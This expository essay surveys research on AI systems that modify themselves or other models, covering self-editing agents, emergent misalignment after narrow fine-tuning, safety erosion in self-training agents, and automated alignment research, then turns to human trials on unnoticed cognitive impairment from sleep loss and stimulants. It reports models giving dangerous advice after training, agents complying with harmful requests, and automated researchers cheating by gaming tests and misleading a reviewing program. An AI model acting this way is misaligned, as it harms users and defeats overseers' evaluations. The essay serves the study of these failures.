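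The gap on SWE-bench widened over time. Among agents that edited themselves, the share of successful attempts rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second, while the share with the fixed editor fell from 42% to 23%. The original agent seems to have become less able to edit its descendants safely as their code diverged from its own, while agents that edited themselves kept up with their changes. This result is the opposite of the damage to the repair loop that Suber feared, at least in a system that discards every child unable to edit code.

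Zhang and colleagues took the higher scores of self-editing agents as a sign that better agents make better improvements, but the logs give little support to this. Working edits by better agents raised scores no more than those by weaker ones, and the average change fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. Self-editing seems to have helped mainly by producing more working copies to select from. This benefit is limited because the success rate started at 43%, so even perfect reliability would multiply the number of working copies by only about 2.3.

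These findings need confirmation, because the analysis is a preprint by a single author and the logs contain only one run of each version on each benchmark. Differences between the runs could come partly from luck early in a run, since every later agent descends from a few early ones. The language models used are also well behind the best of 2026, and a more capable model may choose better edits.

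### Revising instructions that already work

He also ran experiments in which a small language model, with about 4 billion weights, revised its own written instructions. Its short original instructions were to think briefly, end with a line giving the answer in a set form, and use option letters for multiple-choice questions. With these it answered 143 of 180 reasoning questions correctly.

The model then received one question it had got wrong, along with its response and the correct answer, and wrote a diagnosis and new instructions. Of 27 usable revisions, 14 (52%) led to a correct answer on the question that had prompted them, compared with 27% for the other failed questions. Unlike the edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine, these were clearly aimed at the failure, and the model already had the correct answer.

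The revisions nevertheless lowered the total score by 19.0 percentage points on average, and only four of the 27 raised it. A typical revision corrected about 10 wrong answers but made about 44 correct ones wrong.

In a parallel experiment, He first added three bad rules to the instructions. One was to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, and another was to write counts as words. The model did not follow the third, about how to answer navigation questions, but the other two helped reduce its score to 96 correct answers out of 180. Revisions now raised the score by 5.4 points on average, and 21 of 28 were improvements. Each revision corrected about 21 wrong answers and made about 11 correct ones wrong.

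Part of the difference is simple arithmetic. Suppose a revision repairs a share *a* of the wrong answers and breaks a share *b* of the right ones. If there are *W* wrong answers and *R* right ones, the score rises only if

*aW* > *bR*, or *a*/*b* > *R*/*W*.

With the original instructions, *R*/*W* is 143/37, so a revision raises the score only if its repair rate is almost four times its breakage rate. Adding the bad rules changes the ratio to 96/84, and the repair rate then has to be only slightly higher than the breakage rate. The revisions to the faulty instructions repaired 25% of wrong answers and broke 11% of right ones. At those rates, revising the original instructions would have lowered the score by between 3 and 4 points. As in Fisher's model, a change is riskier for an agent that already does well.

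The faulty instructions were also easier to repair because one bad rule caused many of the errors. The model usually edited only the rule it suspected. The original instructions had no bad rule to find, so the model usually rewrote everything.

Much of the loss from rewriting came from answers that were too long or in the wrong format. In 30% of the cases where a previously correct answer was marked wrong after a revision, the model ran out of space before answering. In another 28%, it used the wrong format or left out the required final line. Revisions that changed the original instructions' sentence on length and format lowered the score by 26.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for revisions that kept it word for word. Allowing longer responses and accepting other formats reduced the average loss from 19.0 points to 9.8.

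### Blaming the wrong cause

The model's diagnoses show how a bad rule can survive a review by the agent that follows it. Following a rule to write counts as words, the model would answer "five" when the correct answer was "5", then see its answer marked wrong. In six of 12 such cases, it diagnosed a failure to follow the rule, although it had followed the rule exactly. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

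The request for a revision included an instruction to keep the rules on the format of the final answer, which might explain why the model kept this one. But when He removed that instruction and tried again, only one revision in 11 solved the problem. The model did better with the rounding rule. In five of six cases it recognised that it had rounded when it should not have, and restricted the rule.

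These numbers are small, and the paper contradicts itself about who classified the diagnoses, naming an AI assistant in one place and the author in another. The example is still a clear case of the judging loop, because the model used the rule to decide what a correct answer should have been, so evidence against the rule looked like disobedience.

### Protecting one line and finding the right place to edit

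In a second study, the experimental program added the sentence about length and format after the model had finished its revision, so the model could not change it. The revisions were also scored on questions that had not been used to make or select them. Revisions of sound instructions lowered the score by between 0.2 and 1.0 points, depending on the kind of feedback, compared with 19.0 in the first study. The studies differed in other ways, including the questions and the layout of the instructions, so protecting the sentence may not account for the whole improvement. But protecting it took little effort, and the first study had linked much of the loss to that sentence.

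Telling the model where to make a change helped a great deal. The second study divided the instructions into seven sections and planted only the rounding rule. In one comparison, the model saw a failure unrelated to arithmetic. Its revisions repaired 65% of the errors that the rule caused in the new questions when it could edit only the arithmetic section, but 8% when it could rewrite everything.

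This is not a general argument for narrow edits. When He repeated the study with another small model, edits to one section broke more correct answers than complete rewrites did. The experimenter also knew which section contained the error, having planted it, whereas an agent that edits itself often has to guess.

He also tested an agent that answered questions about an imaginary shop by writing short programs, using a library of helper code that it could edit. Even without planted bugs, it failed whole groups of questions because it passed dates in the wrong form and compared dollars with cents. When he directed it to the relevant piece of code or guidance, its edits raised the score on new questions by 9.8 points. A single change can therefore also fix faults that nobody planted.

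The second study also ran sequences of eight revisions to see whether small effects would build up. It kept a revision only if the score on a separate set of questions did not drop. Sequences of complete rewrites gained an average of 14.5 points when they started from the instructions with the rounding rule, because they removed the rule, and 0.4 points when they started from sound instructions. Selection prevented the large losses, but it could not improve the instructions when the model proposed nothing better than the current ones.

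### Looking for causes by comparison

If edits go wrong because the agent misjudges the cause of a failure, better evidence about causes should help. Developers of later systems have used the archive to provide that evidence. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, changed the selection of parents to favour agents whose descendants have done well, even if those agents' own scores are ordinary.

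Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, also changed the evidence used for each edit. Their system can revise an agent after a single failure, but it can also compare the agent's attempts at two different tasks and look for a shared weakness. It can also compare attempts at the same task by two agents from different lines of descent. If only one succeeded, the agent that failed tries to identify what the other did differently and add that ability to its own code.

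Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. An agent has many parts, some of them faulty, and can solve a task only if every part the task requires works. Suppose each task requires eight parts, and the agent fails one task because a single part is faulty. If it picks one of the eight at random to repair, it has a one in eight chance of picking the right one. If a second task fails because of the same faulty part, and the two tasks share only two parts, the fault must be in one of those two, so the chance rises to one half.

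The comparison helps only if the failures have a common cause. If two different faults were responsible, both shared parts might work, and the agent would then change one unnecessarily. Liu and colleagues' proof assumes the comparison is sound. Their simulations set in advance how much more likely a comparison is to lead to a repair, so they show how much that advantage would help but not whether real agents have it.

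In the real experiments, the system raised an agent's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing its language model. The resulting agent scored 96.9% when the researchers gave it a different language model. Liu and colleagues report consistent gains over the earlier systems on both Polyglot and SWE-bench.

A final score of this kind reflects both the quality of the edits and the effect of selecting among them. To separate the two, He recommends that developers choose the failure behind each edit at random and, before discarding any versions, record what the edit repaired and what it broke. For the comparison-based edits, this record would show whether they find the true cause more often or the system has only become better at choosing among its copies.

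## Experiments in which language models are changed by further training

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around a language model, but the model's weights stayed the same. Further training changes the weights. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. To train it on an example, a program calculates how a slight increase in each weight would affect the probability of the example's wording, *P*. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that makes the wording more likely:

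new weight = old weight + η × (slope of log *P* with respect to that weight),

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A weight that helps the model write computer code usually affects many other things it does, so the step changes those too. The calculation takes account only of the training examples and gives no warning about anything else.

Subtracting a model's old weights from its new ones gives millions or billions of small, unlabeled numbers, so people can't read what changed the way a programmer can by comparing two versions of a line of code. They find out what training did mostly by asking the model questions, and they can miss changes that their questions don't test.

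### A narrow fault with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on thousands of programming requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to programming, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). This spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Researchers chose the examples and ran the training, so the model did not modify itself, but the experiment is evidence that a change to a model's weights can affect behaviour unrelated to the training examples.

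Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that bad advice has the same effect. They trained copies of GPT-4o on answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Copies trained on correct answers behaved normally, while those trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. One copy trained only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted to make money quickly. The effect also appeared in a model that was rewarded for wrong answers it wrote itself, so it does not depend on copying text from a bad source.

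The change to the weights can be compact. A method called LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In its simplest form, the addition to a table of weights is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so 10,000 trained numbers determine 25 million changes in a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues, who produced emergent misalignment with an addition of this kind to a single table.

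Wang and colleagues also identified part of what had changed inside the model. They used a second network to split the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million patterns, then looked for those that had become more active after the bad training. Ten of these strongly influenced misbehaviour. The most influential one normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the altered copies behave better. This suggests that a model trained to give bad advice about cars learns to do so by imitating a bad character, and picks up that character's other habits too.

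The toxic persona pattern became more active when only 5% of the training examples were wrong, although tests of behaviour still found no misalignment at that point. Looking inside a model can therefore reveal some changes earlier than asking it questions. But the researchers already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, and they admit that finding an unknown one would be harder. Another proposed internal sign, sudden turns in the direction of the weight changes, has proved less reliable. Earlier work had linked these turns to emergent misalignment, but when Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the misalignment in a different model in *An Emergent Mirage*, the turns did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

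### Models that train themselves

Some systems let a model decide what to train on. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as a procedure a system writes to change itself. In a system called SEAL, the model writes training examples and settings, and a fixed program uses them to update the model's weights.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) tested what happens when self-edits accumulate. A model using SEAL received a series of passages, made a self-edit after each one, and was repeatedly tested on the earlier passages. Its performance on earlier tasks gradually declined, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The model had not been trained to preserve what it already knew.

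A model that forgets a passage will do badly on questions about it, so the loss is easy to detect. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined whether self-improving models became less likely to refuse harmful requests and avoid danger, a loss that the models' own scores would not reveal. They call self-improvement with unintended, harmful results "misevolution", and they studied it in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

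To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues examined three existing methods of self-training. In Absolute-Zero, one model invents programming tasks, solves them and learns from whether its solutions are correct. They tested four models that use this method, with 7 or 14 billion weights, before and after self-training. They did the same with AgentGen, a 70-billion-weight model that learns from planning tasks in environments a language model has generated, and with SEAgent, which practises using a computer on progressively harder tasks.

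All the Absolute-Zero and AgentGen models became less safe. SEAgent got worse in most categories of risk. Before self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and no longer recognised the danger of the websites.

To see whether the losses accumulated, Shao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight models with Absolute-Zero for 200 steps. Every ten steps, they tested the models on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The share of safe responses fell gradually over the run, which suggests that each round of self-training made the models slightly less safe.

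The damage occurred even though the models had generated no explicitly harmful material. The reward depended on solving tasks, not on refusing, so nothing in the training preserved refusals. Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is often shallow and easy to erode. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had reported in 2024 that ordinary further training can unintentionally weaken a model's safety, so the experiment does not show that letting a model choose its own lessons is worse than choosing them for it.

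### Changes to memory, tools and workflow

An agent can also change its behaviour without changing its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a model with 480 billion weights, work on 50 software problems for three rounds and write down strategies it had learned. The agent's refusal rate on 160 requests for malicious code was 99.4% without these notes in its input and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

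In another test, seven leading models of 2025 received records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with a rating for each action. Several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the ratings against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. For example, a medical agent reassured someone who had been shot and suggested deep breaths. None of the models behaved this way without the records. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the test shows how easily misleading experience can sway a model, but not how often an agent would acquire such experience.

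They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built up its own records. Its behaviour stayed stable for more than 50 rounds and then suddenly became much worse. Shortly before the decline, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. A safety test after 50 rounds would have missed the decline. The evidence is thin, though, because each check used only ten questions.

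A workflow is the order in which an agent carries out its steps. Shao and colleagues used a program to find a better workflow for coding problems. The best one generated three answers separately and combined them into one. It looked harmless, but the agent's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Most of this drop may have come from giving the agent three chances to comply. If it refused each time with probability 0.363, independently of its other attempts, and the final step always chose an answer with code over a refusal, it would refuse overall only when all three attempts were refusals. The probability of that is 0.363³, or about 4.8%. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the close match is partly luck. The researchers did observe that the final step tended to pick the more detailed answer, which was sometimes the more harmful one.

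The experiments with tools found poor security habits. In 25 tests, an agent could write a tool for a harmless task and was then given a similar task where security mattered. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, because the tool was flawed or they used it carelessly. In a second experiment, agents had to decide whether to adopt public software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The most cautious model rejected only 7.3% of it. When Shao and colleagues told the model to assess the software's safety first, it rejected 69.0%, so its failures came largely from not checking unless told to. Neither experiment compared an agent before and after a change, so they cannot show that self-modification made the agent less safe.

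### Restoring a stored copy

A developer can undo training exactly by loading a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved beforehand. With the same input and settings, the model will then behave as it did before. The developer does not need to know what the training changed. If the agent has also acquired notes, tools or a new workflow, the developer has to return those to their earlier state separately. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping records of every self-modification and a tested way to return to an earlier version, though they did not test such a system.

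Gradual harm is hard to notice, and it makes it hard to know which checkpoint to restore. Suppose a model's rate of safe responses falls by half a percentage point between checkpoints, which are saved every ten steps. On a test with 400 requests, each checkpoint would give only two fewer safe responses than the one before, which a developer might dismiss as noise. After 200 steps, the rate would have fallen by ten points. The decline is much easier to see when every checkpoint is compared with the original model instead of the previous checkpoint.

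Restoring an old checkpoint also discards anything useful the model has learned since, so developers often try to correct the new model's behaviour with more training instead.

### Training the bad behaviour away

In early work on emergent misalignment, a small amount of further training nearly eliminated a model's misaligned answers, but some misbehaviour remained. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level even after longer training. The copy trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on secure code. Good examples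 from another field seem to have suppressed the general misbehaviour without fully removing the fault that caused it.

Harmful examples can help correct a misaligned model if it learns to imitate a well-behaved model on them. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with 800 of the examples that had misaligned the model. Its rate of misaligned answers fell close to zero.

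Rao and colleagues at first found that recovery took only 40 good examples. It also seemed to last, because further training on bad financial advice no longer misaligned the model. However, they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, much of the apparent speed of recovery disappeared, and the bad advice could misalign the model again. They studied only one model, with 14 billion weights, so the result may not hold for other models. The study does show that a repair can seem quicker and more durable than it is when good and bad examples differ in some irrelevant way.

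Retraining can also leave misbehaviour that ordinary tests do not detect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then retrained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterwards, the models could seem well behaved on the usual questions but still misbehave when asked to answer in the form of computer code, as they had in the insecure code training.

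The same thing happened when the team mixed good and bad examples in one round of training. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time if it had to use a code format. Without that requirement, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. In another experiment, a model trained on data that included 20% poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues still consider good training worthwhile, because it also tends to reduce misbehaviour when such cues are present. But a tester who does not know what the bad examples looked like may never use the right cue.

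The losses that Shao and colleagues found were harder to repair. They gave one self-trained model additional safety training, which raised its rate of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original level. This may be because the fault was different. A model with emergent misalignment gives harmful answers to innocent questions, but Rao and colleagues found that it handles openly harmful requests much as before. The self-trained models had become more willing to comply with harmful requests. Reversing one of these faults is therefore weak evidence that the other can be reversed.

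Repeated damage and repair may also degrade a model. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model lost some general ability after five rounds of harmful and corrective training, and the later corrections left it less safe than the earlier ones had. This is a small practical sign of the lost teachability that Wang, Dorchen and Jin warned about in their work on self-modifying agents.

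Changes outside the weights should be easier to undo, since deleting an agent's notes removes their influence. Keeping the notes and adding a warning works less well. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes only as references, it refused 66.9% of requests for malicious code, still far below the original 99.4%.

### AI systems that repair other models

Further training can also correct faults when someone has a good way to choose the training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on smaller models from other developers. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing and testing training methods,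 and sharing their results. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

A separate program scored every trained model on three to five tests of the chosen fault. For each test, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the model had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed three-quarters of the gap. The program then combined the results from the tests using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three tests, the ordinary average is about 57%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%. A method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall. The program also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

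The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The top-scoring methods also improved results on an additional test for each fault, which the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. This comparison favors the agents because the human researchers submitted ideas without being able to test and revise them, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

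This is very different from an agent making arbitrary changes to itself. People chose each fault in advance and had several ways to measure it. The agents could not see the test questions or change the scoring. They also altered a separate model, so a failed attempt did not affect their own ability to judge the next one. Using several measures also mattered, because improving a model's score on one test did not produce a general improvement.

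These precautions mattered because the agents sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but some agents made their training data imitate the format of the tests or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of these attempts became a reported result.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model from the same developer. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and any that made one of the ten faults significantly worse were rejected. The best solution, with about 2,400 examples, scored 65% for safety, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was still changing another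 model rather than itself, and the scores came from an external audit.

Many important faults have no reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research is hard to check, AI systems could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither they nor people notice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to such research. They also did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

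## Controlled trials: do people notice what a change did to their judgement?

Developers can compare a trained model with a stored copy of the original. Researchers can't do this with people, but some changes to the mind wear off within hours or days, so they can test the same people with and without the change. If they also ask people how well they did, they can find out whether the change affected performance and whether anyone noticed.

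Suppose a drug leaves someone's test score at 60 out of 100 but raises their own estimate of it from 60 to 70, so that they now overrate themselves by 10 points. If the drug had also raised the score to 70, the higher estimate would be correct. Researchers need each person's score and estimate, because group averages can mislead. If half of a group improve without realising it and the other half believe they have improved but haven't, average performance and average belief will both rise even though everyone is wrong about their own change.

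Practice and expectation can also change both numbers. In the most careful drug trials, each person therefore takes the drug and a placebo (an identical capsule without the drug) on different days, in random order. The trial is double-blind if neither the participants nor the staff know which capsule is which until the tests are over.

### Two weeks of short nights

Researchers can't blind people to sleep loss, because people know how long they were in bed. Van Dongen and co-authors (2003) instead closely monitored 48 healthy adults in a laboratory across two experiments. In one, participants were randomly assigned to 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed for 14 nights. In the other, participants went three nights without sleep.

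Performance got steadily worse on every task in the 4-hour and 6-hour groups. By the end, the deficits were as large as those after up to two nights without sleep. Lapses, which are late or missed responses, rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18 hours a day, which is 2.16 hours over that limit and adds up to about 30 hours in two weeks. Someone who sleeps four hours accumulates about 58.

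Felt sleepiness, however, rose at first and then changed little, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the 4-hour and 6-hour groups. According to *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, a soon.works web article about the experiment, three days without sleep raised ratings on a standard sleepiness scale by more than two points, while 14 short nights raised them by only about one. The article also gives a curvature of 0.24 for the short nights, where 1 would mean a steady rise. If this is the exponent on the number of nights, the increase in sleepiness after 14 nights was only 14^0.24, or about 1.9, times the increase after the first, compared with 14 times for a steady rise.

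Van Dongen and colleagues concluded that people were largely unaware of their growing deficits. That seems likely, but sleepiness ratings don't measure how well people think they are performing. People might get used to feeling tired and still know that they are making more mistakes. They might also compare today with yesterday instead of two weeks ago, and so miss a slow decline.

*Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) supports the finding about performance, reporting that lapses increased steadily over seven days among 18 people allowed three hours in bed a night. Evidence on what people notice is more mixed. In another week-long experiment, how sleepy people felt and how often they lapsed followed a broadly similar pattern, but the feeling tended to change a day earlier.

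People can also notice that they have not recovered. In 2010, Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues restricted sleep to four hours for five nights and then let people catch up for one night. Even after ten hours in bed, neither participants' alertness nor their ratings of sleepiness and fatigue had fully recovered. In a 2026 experiment, *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, people who had been awake for 21 hours felt sleepier and performed worse on a vigilance test. The effects of a single long night awake are probably easier to notice than those that build up over several short nights of sleep, although the week-long experiment suggests that some people notice those too.

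Sleep loss also affects some people much more than others. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that these differences are stable, like a personality trait. A person who measures their lapses after one short night may therefore learn something about how the next will affect them, even if how impaired they feel is a poor guide.

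### Feeling sharper on amphetamine

A drug trial can use a placebo and ask people directly about their performance. Ilieva, Boland and Farah (2012), in *Objective and subjective cognitive enhancing effects of mixed amphetamine salts*, did both with 46 healthy adults aged 21 to 30 who had never used stimulants. Participants took 20 mg of mixed amphetamine salts, sold as Adderall, in some sessions and a placebo in others. They completed 13 measures of memory, self-control, creativity, intelligence and school attainment. The trial had a 95% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation on any one measure, but found no overall improvement on any.

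After the main set of tests, participants rated the capsule's effect on their performance from 1 to 100, with 50 meaning no effect. The average was 55.2 for amphetamine and 50.3 for the placebo, so people slightly overrated the drug on average, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

The ratings also varied much more after amphetamine, with a standard deviation of 14.9 compared with 4.0 after the placebo. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, more than a third of participants rated amphetamine below 50, meaning they thought it had made them worse. Many people could apparently tell that they had taken something but not how it had affected their scores.

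Ilieva and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.06) between how much people felt they had improved and how much they had measurably improved. This is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems. Judging by the paper's statistics, only about 30 people had complete data, so the true correlation could be as high as 0.3. And if the drug helped nobody, the differences between people's measured gains were noise, which even a perfect judge of their own performance could not have predicted.

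The drug may have helped some people. Participants who had scored below the median beforehand did better on amphetamine in three of the 13 measures: recalling words, finding hidden shapes and completing visual patterns. Chance alone would produce at least one such result about half the time, though seldom three. Ilieva and colleagues measured people's starting ability in a separate session, which avoided a common mistake. Suppose they had instead picked people who scored 10 points below average on the placebo. If bad luck accounted for 3 of those points, the same people would have scored about 3 points higher on the other day even without a drug.

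Concern about amphetamine and self-assessment goes back to the Second World War. Ilieva and colleagues cite D. R. Davis, who observed in 1947 that soldiers on amphetamine usually rated its effects more favourably than the experimenter did. They also describe a 1964 trial in which people overestimated their results on a calculus test whether or not they had taken amphetamine, but overestimated them more when they had. A 1997 experiment, however, found no such inflation.

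A drug's effect on mood may explain some of the misplaced confidence, because someone who feels energetic and positive could easily suppose that they are also thinking better. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, Batistela, Bueno and colleagues (2016) gave 36 students and graduates a placebo or 10, 20 or 40 mg of methylphenidate, another stimulant. Attention and memory did not change, but people reported greater wellbeing at 40 mg than on the placebo. In *Neurocognitive, Autonomic, and Mood Effects of Adderall*, a trial with 13 students, 30 mg of Adderall had small and mixed effects on thinking but large effects on energetic, positive mood.

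Stimulants sometimes help healthy people a little. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults*, which pools many experiments, finds an average benefit of 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate and none for dextroamphetamine. It concludes that users think more highly of these drugs than the evidence justifies. Gains this small are roughly what one would expect from the evolutionary argument about memory drugs. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, men who took methylphenidate felt less tired and remembered more the next day. Anyone who felt better on the drug and expected to remember more would, on average, have been right.

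### Working harder on difficult puzzles

Ordinary laboratory tests may miss how stimulants affect longer and more complicated thinking. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 people aged 18 to 35 a placebo, 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine and 200 mg of modafinil, each on a separate day. Each day, they tried eight packing puzzles, twice each. Each puzzle showed 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and participants tried to pack the most valuable set within a weight limit.

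These puzzles are hard because the obvious method, packing the items with the best value per kilogram first, often fails. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and the items are one 6 kg item worth $12 and two 5 kg items worth $9 each. The 6 kg item has the best value per kilogram, but packing it leaves no room for either of the others. Packing the two 5 kg items instead brings $18. With 12 items there are 4,096 possible sets before the weight limit rules some out, so people need a systematic way to search.

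Participants found the best set about half the time, and the drugs had no significant effect on this. But the drugs slightly reduced the value of what people packed, apparently by about 0.3% of the best possible value. They also made people work harder. With methylphenidate, participants spent about 29 seconds longer on a puzzle and made six more moves (putting an item in or taking one out). With dextroamphetamine, they spent about 19 seconds longer and made seven more moves. The increases with modafinil were smaller and not significant.

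Bowman and colleagues also found that each move added less value on all three drugs, which they describe as lower-quality effort. Part of this is arithmetic, because the knapsack starts empty and the average gain per move is therefore roughly the final value divided by the number of moves. Someone who reaches 95% of the best value in 19 moves gains five percentage points per move, but someone who takes 25 moves to get there gains only 3.8, even if the extra moves did no harm. The first full set that participants packed is better evidence of poorer thinking. On the drugs, it shared fewer items with the best set, although the average difference was only about 0.18 items.

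The researchers also report that people who gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs. This result needs replication. People's individual responses to dextroamphetamine closely matched their responses to modafinil but were opposite to their responses to methylphenidate, although methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine act on the brain in similar ways.

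Bowman and colleagues report no self-ratings, so their trial cannot show that anyone misjudged their performance, but it does show how someone could. People can feel themselves working longer and trying more options, but nobody told them whether their answer was the best one. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) used the same kind of puzzle without drugs and found that the few people who reached the best solution did not seem to realise it. If people cannot recognise the best answer when sober, they are unlikely to notice that a drug has made their answers slightly worse.

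### How to blind oneself

Someone experimenting on themselves usually knows what they have taken. Szigeti and colleagues found a way round this for people who microdose, which means regularly taking a psychedelic such as LSD at about a tenth to a fifth of the usual dose. Szigeti, Kartner and colleagues (2021), in *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing*, sent instructions to people who already planned to microdose with their own supply. The participants did the following:

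1. They put microdoses into opaque capsules and left other, identical capsules empty.
2. They sorted the capsules into weekly sets, with four capsules for four labelled days. A microdose week had two capsules with the drug and two without. A placebo week had only empty ones.
3. They made four sets of each kind and put each into an envelope with a printed code that only a scanner could read.
4. They shuffled the envelopes and drew four. The rules of the draw gave them an equal chance of getting zero, two or four microdose weeks.
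5. Each week they opened one envelope, scanned its code and took the capsules on the labelled days.
6. They completed online questionnaires and tests, and then guessed what they had taken.

The researchers could use the code to identify the capsules in each envelope, but participants did not have the key. Participants' feelings on the day were still part of the results, but participants could not choose afterwards which days to count as drug days. Researchers who had not taken the drug compared the results.

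A person could adapt this method to test a drug on themselves, with a friend keeping the key. They could take the drug in four of eight weeks and do the same kind of test at the end of each week. There are 70 ways to choose four weeks out of eight, so if the drug did nothing, the four drug weeks would have the four highest scores with a probability of 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. With only four weeks, two of each kind, there are six possible choices, so a useless drug would produce a perfect result one time in six. A longer trial is also better at detecting a modest effect, which will rarely produce a perfect ordering.

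Of the 240 people who started the trial, 191 finished. After four weeks, the group that had microdosed throughout reported better wellbeing, more mindfulness, greater satisfaction with life and less paranoia than before. The placebo group also became more mindful and less paranoid, and none of these improvements differed significantly between the groups. Judging only by their own improvement, any of the microdosers would reasonably have concluded that microdosing had worked.

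Some people in the placebo group were amazed to learn what they had taken. One wrote, "An empty pill with strong belief/intentions makes nearly everything." Another had noticed more vivid colours and unusually good focus on some days, and believed the result only after counting the unused doses.

The trial does not rule out a small benefit. The microdose group's wellbeing rose by 2.5 points more than the placebo group's on a scale that goes up to 252, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +8. Szigeti and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference this size would take about 1,500 people. They also could not check the drugs' purity or dose, or whether everyone followed the instructions. For example, three friends who prepared their envelopes together all made the same mistake in the order of weeks.

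Even so, the placebo group changes how we should read uncontrolled studies. *Naturally Derived Psilocybin for Therapeutic Use* (2026), a review, describes early field studies in which people seemed more creative after microdosing with psilocybin truffles. Without a comparison group, we can't separate the drug's effect from the effects of practice or hope.

### When the drug gives itself away

Blinding works only if people cannot tell the capsules apart. Participants in the microdosing trial guessed correctly 72% of the time. Overall, about one capsule in four contained the drug, so someone who guessed "microdose" at random a quarter of the time would have been right about 63% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Someone who always guessed "placebo" would have been right 75% of the time, more often than the participants were.

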